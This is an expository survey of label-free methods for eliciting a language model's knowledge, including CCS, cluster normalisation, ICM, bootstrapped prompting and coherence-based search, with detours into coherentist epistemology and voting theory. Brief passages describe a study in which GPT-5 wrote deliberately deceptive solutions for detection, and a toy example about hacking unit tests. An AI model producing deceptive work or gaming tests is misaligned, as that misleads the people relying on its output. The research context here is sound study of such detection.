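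Farquhar and colleagues also changed only the instructions, using TruthfulQA, a dataset whose questions invite common misconceptions. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a plain prompt but rose with instructions to answer literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and the instructions may have encouraged that. Either way, someone without labels would not know which prompt to choose. The other two models showed less systematic differences, and T5-11B was mostly at chance.

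Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. Any such set of beliefs can be consistent, so they expect that more consistency checks would not distinguish it from the model's own knowledge.

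### Why prominent features win

CCS and PCA gave similar answers in these experiments. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, or 68% if both were 80% accurate. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case Farquhar and colleagues examined. Some of the extra agreement may be because both methods fail on the same hard questions, but they also reward similar things.

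Let X = θ · φ⁺ and Y = θ · φ⁻. Normalisation gives both an average of zero, so, as Laurito and colleagues show,

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY.

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero along θ, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, as consistency requires. PCA finds the direction with the largest total, so it favours any feature that differs strongly between the two texts in a pair, whether or not that feature is truth.

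In Burns and colleagues' tests, PCA was right 70.1% of the time and CCS 71.2%. This small difference, which Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out, suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and not from the new loss. Fry and colleagues reached the same conclusion after comparing several losses on four models, on which PCA averaged 73.1% and CCS 71.1%.

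Fry and colleagues also found that a probe's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the text, and a decoder, which generates the answer. On one dataset, a probe on the encoder gave confident probabilities but was right 52.3% of the time, while a probe on the decoder gave probabilities close to 1/2 and was right 97.8% of the time.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) separated the effects of the two loss terms using Llama-2-7b. On Amazon reviews, the probe reached 93% accuracy when trained on the full loss, 94% on the confidence term alone, and 67% on the consistency term alone. The paper found that the confidence term draws the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. A consistent direction with little variation may not represent any feature, since both texts then get probabilities near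 1/2. The confidence term helps when truth is a prominent difference between the texts, but it draws the probe to other prominent features just as readily.

The COPA example has no inserted words. COPA is a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, such as why a bar closed. The direction with the strongest contrast appeared to track whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as guests being gracious or going hungry, and it did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The second strongest direction picked the right answer 70% of the time.

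Even when CCS finds accurate answers, it does not find a unique direction. Roger trained 20 probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over the series, and on UnifiedQA it dropped from 92% to 91% between the first probe and the second. Researchers disagree about whether these probes represent many truth-like features or the same one repeatedly. Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights were about 75% accurate on some easy datasets when he used the labels to choose the better orientation, so 50% accuracy is too low a baseline for judging CCS.

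### Removing the distracting feature

"Banana" can affect the probe even though both texts in a pair end with the same added word, whose effect should cancel in the difference between them. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model may represent a combination of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana", separately from the features themselves. Along some direction, the difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts might then be 3 in every "Banana" pair and 1 in every "Shed" pair. Normalisation subtracts the overall average of 2, leaving 1 and −1. A probe along this direction can be consistent and confident on every pair, but it detects only the added word.

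Their remedy, *cluster normalisation*, starts by averaging the two activations in each pair. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so the average shows little about which is which, but it reflects what the texts have in common, such as the added word. The method then groups pairs with similar averages into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. In the example, the "Banana" pairs lose their own average of 3 and the "Shed" pairs lose theirs of 1, so nothing remains for the probe to detect.

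On Mistral-7B with random words added, cluster normalisation raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. The method can remove a distraction only if the clustering finds it, but nobody has to identify the distraction in advance. Laurito and colleagues say the method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates, for example when writing as a character. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on part of their harder 2026 tests, described in the next section, and it did not change their conclusions.

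## Letting a pretrained model's predictions choose the labels

A language model pretrained on a large amount of text can often predict the answer to one question from the answers to others. In 2025, Wen and colleagues used this ability to choose among the sets of labels that pass the consistency checks. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Unlike CCS, ICM assumes that the correct labels are easier for the model to predict in this way than other consistent labels are.

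### How the search works

Wen and colleagues rewrite each task as a list of claims to label "True" or "False". In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, each claim is a proposed solution. The prompt gives the problem and the solution, followed by "I think this Claim is", and the model predicts the next word. To measure how predictable a label is, they put all the other claims and their current labels into the prompt and read off the probability that the model gives to the label in question. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the claims gives the *mutual predictability* of the labels. The score for a labelled set D is

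U(D) = α × (mutual predictability of D) − (inconsistencies in D),

where the number α sets the balance between the two terms. They start with α = 50 and sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

A set of 2,000 claims has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM instead builds up a labelling in steps:

1. Label eight randomly chosen claims at random, and repair any contradictions.
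2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the result if the total score has risen. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep the result with probability e^(−d/T), and otherwise undo it. Then return to step 2.

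The number T is the *temperature*, which starts at 10 and gradually falls. The search has a 61% chance of keeping a result that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some worse results early helps the search escape from labellings that no single change can improve. This technique is called *simulated annealing*.

Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between starting with none and randomly labelling every claim. With no examples in the prompt, the task was not clear enough, and the model's labels were little better than random. When every claim started with a random label, the search often got stuck in a poor labelling. With eight, the search typically needed two to four steps per claim.

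The order of steps 3 and 4 also matters. A correct new label may contradict a wrong one already in the set. If the search compared scores before repairing the contradiction, it might reject the correct label and keep the wrong one.

### What logic, predictions and the word "True" contribute

If labels are chosen only for predictability, labeling every claim "True" is a trivial solution, because the model can learn the pattern from the prompt and predict each label with near certainty. Consistency rules block this when some of the claims cannot be true together. Wen and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses to users' requests. Each claim says that one response is more helpful and harmless than the other. Without the rule that two responses cannot each be better than the other, the search almost always gave every claim the same label. On TruthfulQA, the search rarely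 gave every claim the same label, and removing the rule made the results only moderately worse.

The penalty for contradictions is weak by itself. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so each pair lowers the score by 2. With α at 50, the score drops by the same amount when the probability of one label falls from 90% to about 86%. This helps explain why many contradictions remained when they relied on the penalty, and why they added the repair step.

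Logic leaves most of the choice open, as a small example from their paper shows. It has four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two must have opposite labels, and so must the last two, which leaves four consistent labellings out of sixteen. Two of them favour good conduct in one pair and bad conduct in the other, so they follow no simple pattern. The other two follow a simple pattern, since (False, True, False, True) favours good conduct in both pairs and (True, False, True, False) favours bad conduct in both. A model with no information about the words "True" and "False" would have no basis for choosing between these two.

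A pretrained model has seen "True" and "False" used many times. After "I think this claim is", it tends to give "True" a higher probability if people would usually accept the claim. Its predictions therefore distinguish a set of labels from its reverse, which the CCS loss does not. Logic sometimes helps with this too. If a mathematics problem comes with several wrong solutions that give different answers, reversing the correct labels would mark all of them "True", which breaks the rule that two different answers cannot both be correct. The rule for comparing two responses doesn't help, because it still holds after a reversal.

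One experiment suggests that the model's understanding of the labels is quite robust. Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with eight wrong labels, as if "True" meant "false". Accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the initial labels. The starting point matters much less here than in the earlier gradient descent examples, where nothing moved the model back toward the truth.

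### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues trained or prompted Llama 3 models with the labels that ICM found, then tested the models on new claims. They used a model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the other tasks. The table compares the results with those from several alternatives, including labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

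| Task | Correct labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's judgements) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not reported |

ICM did much better than CCS, even though the CCS figures are for the network's best layer and the better of the two orientations, choices that make some use of the correct answers.

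The author gender task tests whether the method can draw out an ability that people lack. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model must identify the one written by the man. Wen and colleagues hired five people to do the task, and they were right about 60% of the time, while ICM was right about 80% of the time. Examples labelled by these people also failed to bring out the model's full ability.

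The errors in ICM's labels do less harm than random errors. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some labels in a correct set until the set was as accurate as ICM's. Models given these labels did substantially worse than models given ICM's. A possible reason is that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern the model already represents, whereas random mistakes contradict it.

They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Long conversations do not all fit in one prompt, so they used a version of ICM that fine-tunes the model on some of the labels to predict the rest. This version labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". People chose these three qualities but labelled none of the pairs. They used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores.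 A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method could not solve. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The correct label always favoured that poem, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels that favour the sun poems are consistent with one another, but neither the prompt nor the model's general predictions about good poetry would lead it to choose them. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can find only concepts that are already salient, or prominent, to the model.

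### Simpler methods and later replications

Much of ICM's success does not depend on its elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The simplest, putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt, closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Even when their labels are wrong, the examples seem to help by showing the model the kind of task and the form of the answer.

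In *bootstrapped prompting*, the model first labels some claims with no examples. A selection of these labelled claims, half "True" and half "False", then goes into the prompt as examples for labelling other claims, and the process repeats. When Shrivastava and colleagues also made the labels consistent after each round, this closed 83–100% of the gap. Bootstrapped prompting often has a similar effect to directly maximizing mutual predictability, because the model predicts each new label from earlier ones.

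They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA results. Wen and colleagues describe their rule for this dataset as "different answers cannot both be true", but the rule they applied used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if both were correct or both incorrect, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the dataset lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers. The rule makes the model give all four the same label, so if it labels one obvious mistake "False", it must label the others "False" too. Some of the 90.9% accuracy may come from this leak. The other datasets do not have this problem.

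Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. When they used the published code and original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Knowing when to stop the search at its peak accuracy would require correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

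The original prompts also ended with an extra space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved the model's answers without any training, so Wen and colleagues' comparison may overstate how much ICM adds.

The simple methods stopped performing as well as fine-tuning on correct labels when the training sets grew. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 percentage points. The simple methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to about 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which a method that only draws out existing abilities cannot do. They did not test ICM on the larger sets.

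In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) later had more success with ICM on a different kind of task, predicting the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of an American political party. They ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labelling with the highest score. With Llama-3.1-70B, examples labelled by ICM led to 71.7% accuracy on an international opinion survey, against 71.2% for examples with the groups' actual majority answers. On an American survey, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Labels that were equally accurate but less predictable from one another led to accuracy about eight points lower on both surveys.

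Mahbub and colleagues tested the method with six models on four datasets, and it worked less well for some models and groups. With the smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, using ICM's examples gave worse results than using no examples on three of the four datasets. Even with the large Llama model, accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and it fell for Brazil.

These experiments also give a reason to doubt that predictability indicates truth. The same search finds Democrats' opinions when the prompt describes a Democrat and Republicans' opinions when it describes a Republican. Both sets of answers are predictable, but they contradict each other on many questions. Farquhar and colleagues had raised the same problem for CCS.

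### The likeliest set of answers

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to a complete set of answers. To compute it, they multiply the probability of the first answer by the probability of the second given the first, and so on, then take the logarithm. If the model follows the rules of probability, the order of the questions doesn't change the result. Real language models follow those rules only approximately, and the order of the examples in a prompt can affect their predictions.

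The most likely set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In their example, a person says which sauce they use on burgers and which on French fries. The table gives the joint probabilities, with a negligible term set to zero.

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
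| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3, while mustard and "other" have 0.35 each. For fries, mayonnaise again has 0.3, while ketchup and "other" have 0.35 each. Choosing the most likely answer to each question separately could therefore give mustard and ketchup, which have a joint probability of only 0.175. The most likely pair is mayonnaise for both, at 0.3.

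The better pair depends on the goal. Mayonnaise for both has the best chance of getting both answers right, but it gets only 0.6 answers right on average, while mustard and ketchup get 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. Choosing the most likely complete set can therefore lower the expected number of correct answers, even if the model's probabilities are perfectly accurate.

Joint probability can also be interpreted as *description length*. An efficient code uses short strings for probable messages and long strings for improbable ones, so a message of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Mayonnaise for both takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Maximizing joint probability therefore means finding the set of answers with the shortest description in a code based on the model. A set that follows one familiar pattern has a short description because the earlier answers make the later ones easy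 to predict.

ICM's mutual predictability is related to joint probability, but it scores each answer given all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose that only 2% of people used mayonnaise for both, and the other four pairs had probabilities of 24.5% each. Mayonnaise on burgers would still predict mayonnaise on fries with certainty, and the reverse, so this pair would have the highest possible mutual predictability even though its joint probability was the lowest of the five. Mutual predictability measures how well the answers support each other, but not how plausible the whole set is. This is also why it can favour giving every claim the same label.

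To search for probable sets, Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it given all the other current answers. They prove that the sampler eventually visits each set in proportion to its probability, or favours the most likely sets more strongly if it sharpens each draw. The proof requires that the sampler can reach every set by changing one answer at a time, which it cannot do in the table. A sampler that starts at mustard and ketchup never reaches mayonnaise for both, because mayonnaise with ketchup has a probability of zero. If the zeros were 0.001 instead, with the four larger entries reduced to match, the sampler could reach that set, but while the answer for fries was ketchup, it would draw mayonnaise for burgers only about 0.3% of the time.

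### What the optimality theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove a result about which model should supply the probabilities. Their setting includes N questions with correct answers attached, so it is not entirely label-free. A learner chooses the set of answers that maximizes

(share of the N known answers it gets right) − √[(2ℓ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where ℓ is the description length of the set in bits and δ is the largest allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The second term penalizes complicated sets of answers, which might fit the known answers by luck. The shorter the description of the truth, the better the guarantee. With 10,000 known answers and δ at 1%, it promises about 80% accuracy if the true answers take 100 bits to describe, and about 71% if they take 200.

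Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where the correct answers come from a random source. Its guarantee is best when the model has the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from that source. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from the source with a code based on the model. They argue that a pretrained language model is the natural choice because it has learned from the largest available sample.

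The theorem applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much greater than the average description length. If that length is 100 bits, δ must be far smaller than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the result covers only extremely unlikely bad outcomes. It also compares lower bounds on accuracy instead of accuracy itself. Qiu and colleagues point out that a method with the best worst-case bound can still do worse than others in typical cases, and they did not test the method directly against others. For methods like ICM, which drop the term for known answers, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture, with the informal argument that a pretrained model already reflects known answers from its training data.

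The theorem also ranks models by how close they are to the source of correct answers, whereas pretraining brings a model close to the source of its training text. These sources differ wherever people often write false things. Even the best available model may give a common misconception a higher probability than the truth, and the theorem does not limit how far that model can be from the source of correct answers.

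To the objection that their method could settle on a conspiracy theory, Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretraining data make most such sets of beliefs improbable, but they leave open whether this is enough to determine the truth uniquely. They require the true set to have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. This condition does not guarantee that the search will find the true set. Suppose a model assigns five sets of answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average description length is about 2.05 bits. If the true set is the one with a probability of 0.3, its description takes 1.74 bits and meets the condition, but the search would choose the false set whose probability is 0.4.

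Their experiments gave mixed results. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A much weaker model assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. Scoring related solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more than those of the deceptive ones, which helped the weak model detect deception. In another experiment, Gibbs sampling improved a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds.

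In a third experiment, the search settled on a style. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 12 science questions and 4 emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, with its other answers as context. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers became more like the emotional ones. One reply about photosynthesis called it a "sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Answers in a shared style are easier to predict from one another, whatever their content. Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect clearly, and two other setups gave similar but less consistent results.

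### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on datasets designed to be less favourable to them. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute. They also tested CCS, PCA and easy-to-hard generalisation. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and they answered without writing out any reasoning.

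In the first group of tests, the text contained a prominent feature unrelated to the correct answer. Each GSM8K problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and writing one solution in a different tense changed most by less than 2. A professor's opinion is presumably much more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, as Alice's opinion was in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

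Other tests used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly found political leaning. When the question was whether it was factually correct, every method except some ensembles, described below, still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The result was similar for comments from a news site. When the question was which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. The words "True" and "False" can determine which side of a division a model labels true, but in these tests even a direct question did not reliably determine which division the model made.

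The second group of tests varied the balance of the training data. The CCS and PCA probes became much less accurate when trained only on correct GSM8K solutions, as expected from the effect of normalisation on one-sided data. Normalisation should have caused the same problem when they were trained only on incorrect solutions, but both probes did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

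Imbalance is likely in practice because many safety tasks involve looking for rare failures. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75, with 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The imbalance could not affect that probe because it never used the command data. Results were already poor with balanced data, which they attribute partly to irrelevant features such as the length of the text.

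The third group mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. To measure whether a method was confident only about the mathematics, Canavan and colleagues calculated

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(m_G − m_P)²],

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for mathematics and politics, and m_G and m_P are their averages. It equals 50% if the two kinds of claim receive the same spread of scores, and approaches 100% if all the political claims receive scores near the average for mathematics. Every method that did not train on labels for this task scored below 60%, including some that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

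CCS and bootstrapped prompting failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics, a consistent and confident division of the data, but not the intended one. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting labelled all the politically liberal answers correct. It treated political questions like factual ones, and each round of labels strengthened the pattern.

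### Combining several probes or adding easy labels

One of the two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes. They hoped at least some would detect truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. The probes used either random directions or the leading directions from PCA. To combine them without labels, they added one probe at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples. The result depends on what most of the probes detect, so it can still favour a prominent feature over truth.

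The other remedy uses labels from an easy task. A method that looks for patterns in the hard data may find several prominent features, and the easy labels could show which to ignore. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on the sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy number comparisons. They also weighted the ensembles, giving more influence to probes that ranked true comparisons above false ones.

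These methods sometimes helped, but none worked reliably on all three kinds of test. For example, ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature in LIAR but not toxicity in the news comments. Rescaling the probes so that their scores varied equally made the ensembles worse on the problems with a professor's opinion.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and they acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. They also used the correct answers to choose the better orientation for the label-free probes, as Burns and colleagues had done, so the reported scores are better than someone without labels could expect. That person also couldn't directly tell if a method had found political leaning or a professor's opinion instead of truth.

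## Assuming that initial judgements are better than chance

Another way to single out the true world is to assume that the initial judgements are right more often than chance, which can hold even if truth is not the most predictable pattern in a set of answers. This approach also needs the errors to be reasonably independent, but language models often make the same mistakes.

### How accuracy breaks the tie

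Suppose eleven people glimpse the ball in poor light. Each of them judges its color and its material, and each judgement is independently right with probability r. Seven of the eleven call the ball yellow, and three call it wooden. If yellow and red were equally likely beforehand, the odds for yellow are [r/(1 − r)]³, because three more people said "yellow" than "red". The odds against wood are [r/(1 − r)]⁵.

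With r at 0.6, these odds are about 3.4 to 1 and 7.6 to 1, so the probability that the ball is yellow plastic is 68%. With r at 0.4, the same judgements give red wood a probability of 68%. With r at 0.5, all four worlds remain equally likely. Only the assumption about r differs between these cases, and it determines which world scores best.

A majority of N judges, where N is odd, is right with a probability equal to the sum of

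C(N, j) rʲ (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ʲ

over every j greater than N/2. Condorcet published the idea in 1785, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for repeated answers from a language model.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

These figures are for judges who make their mistakes independently. If ten of the eleven copy the first, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge.

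Shared errors can also make a majority worse than a single judge. Suppose half the questions are easy and each judge gets 90% of them right, while the other half contain a trap and each judge gets only 30% of them right. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of eleven judges is right on nearly all the easy questions but only about 8% of the trap questions, so it is right 54% of the time overall. Adding more judges brings this closer to 50%. Voting helps only on questions where each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and we can't tell which questions those are from the judges' average accuracy.

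### The alternative-systems objection

Philosophers have argued about a similar tie. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, not by resting on a foundation. They usually mean that the beliefs support one another, which takes more than obeying the rules of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the *alternative-systems objection* is that any coherent system has equally coherent rivals that contradict it. If coherence were enough to justify beliefs, it would justify every one of these systems.

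Laurence BonJour answered in 1985 by giving observation a special role. According to Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, BonJour required a system to treat a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs, such as those from perception, as highly reliable. He argued that if such a system stays coherent and stable over a long period, its beliefs are probably true, because new observations keep arriving and a false system would have trouble accommodating them. Training only on coherence and confidence doesn't test beliefs against new observations in this way.

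C. I. Lewis had described a more modest role for coherence in 1946. He imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Their agreement can make the story very probable, because they would be unlikely to all choose the same falsehood. But Lewis insisted that each report must have some credibility of its own. The events in a novel also fit together, but that is no reason to think they happened. BonJour replied that the witnesses need no initial credibility, and that even habitual liars would eventually be convincing if they agreed independently.

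### When agreement between witnesses is evidence

We can test this with a crime that has k equally likely suspects. Each of two witnesses independently names the culprit with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other suspects at random. Both name the culprit with probability r². Both name the same innocent person with probability (1 − r)²/(k − 1). If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

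r² / [r² + (1 − r)²/(k − 1)].

The table gives the results for ten suspects, including those for a third witness.

| Accuracy of each witness | One report | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Chance here is 1/k, or 10%. If witnesses are right more often than that, their agreement makes a story more credible, even if each is usually wrong. If they are right exactly 10% of the time, their agreement adds nothing, however many there are, and if they are right less often, it makes the story less credible.

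This may resolve much of the dispute between Lewis and BonJour. On Roche's reading, BonJour counted a witness as having no credibility if a report was as likely to be false as true. Agreement between such witnesses is strong evidence when there are ten suspects. Lewis was right under the stricter definition, in which a report has no credibility if it leaves the probability of what it claims unchanged.

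The stricter result can seem wrong because it is natural to imagine that an unknown witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar, which already assumes an accuracy of 50%, far better than chance with ten suspects. A witness who always lies can name any of the nine innocent suspects, and so names any particular one only one time in nine. A witness whose report has no credibility must therefore be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

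The formula also assumes that mistaken witnesses spread their errors evenly. If two witnesses are each right 30% of the time and always blame the same innocent person when they are wrong, an answer they agree on is right only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 16%, of the time, compared with 30% for a single report.

### Olsson's proof and Huemer's replies

Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that independent reports with no individual credibility remain useless when combined, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let A be a statement, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that it is true. If the first report leaves the probability of A unchanged, Bayes's theorem implies that the report is equally likely whether A is true or false. The same goes for the second. If the reports are also independent once the truth of A is fixed, the chance of getting both is the product of their separate chances. That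 product is the same whether A is true or false, so

P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A).

Huemer later rejected the conditions behind this argument. In 2011 he proposed a weaker definition of a report without credibility, P(A | E₁, not E₂) = P(A), which means that one report leaves the probability of A unchanged if the other witness does not confirm it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this condition, together with a different account of independence, is compatible with agreement raising the probability of A. However, P(A | E₁) is a weighted average of P(A | E₁, E₂) and P(A | E₁, not E₂). If agreement raises the probability, the first of these is higher than P(A) and the second equals it, so the first report raises the probability of A by itself. Huemer's witnesses therefore have some individual credibility in Olsson's sense.

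Another reply drops the assumption that the sources are independent. *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer, 2007) derives a condition under which two sources that lack individual credibility can still raise the probability of what they agree on. Suppose, artificially, that two witnesses who know the color of a ball toss a coin to decide what to say, but arrange to give the same report if the ball is yellow and opposite reports if it is not. Either report alone is no evidence of the color, but if both say "yellow", a listener who knows about the arrangement can conclude that the ball is yellow. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) finds another exception, for witnesses who also agree on incidental details. These replies show that the theorem needs its assumptions, but none of them derives truth from consistency alone.

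### Raters without an answer key

Statisticians face the same problem when several people label data and nobody knows the right labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the model's key assumption is that the raters' answers are independent given the true label.

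In a simple version with two possible labels, rater i is right with probability pᵢ on every item. The probability of the recorded answers is then a product with one factor for each answer, which is pᵢ if the answer matches the true label and 1 − pᵢ if it does not. If we reverse every true label and replace every pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ, matches become mismatches and vice versa, but every factor stays the same. The reversed solution always fits the data as well as the original.

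Three raters show how much the data can still establish. Let wᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is positive for a rater who does better than chance and negative for one who does worse. If two raters agree on a fraction a of the items, then

2a − 1 = w₁w₂.

Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products w₁w₂, w₁w₃ and w₂w₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so w₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The three accuracies are therefore either 90%, 80% and 70%, or 10%, 20% and 30%. Collecting more answers would make these estimates more precise but would not show which set is correct.

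*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists assumptions that researchers use to make the choice: every rater is at least 50% accurate, the average rater is, or one particular rater is. *Snorkel* (2017) applies the model to labelling rules instead of people and uses a guarantee that requires an average accuracy above 50%.

None of these assumptions protects against shared errors. Suppose three raters are each right 60% of the time, but the second copies the first, while the third's errors are independent of theirs. The first two agree on everything, and each agrees with the third on 52% of items. The same calculation, with the raters assumed to be better than chance, gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the third 52%.

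### What a language model can learn from itself

A language model can generate answers and then score them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how this could help, since processing a model's own outputs cannot add information that the model lacks. They suggest that some of the model's knowledge is hard to reach by ordinary generation.

As with the sauces for burgers and fries, a program that picks the most likely word at each step can miss the most likely complete response. Finding that response can be very hard in general, but the model can easily score a response it is given.

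Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any process that moves a model toward the responses it scores highest. In their experiments, generating 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often improved accuracy. With one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. They acknowledge that their theory assumes the most probable response is useful. Their simplest training method also requires good responses to be probable enough under the original model to appear among the samples.

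### Training on the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (2025), is one method that rewards a model for giving its most common answer to a question.

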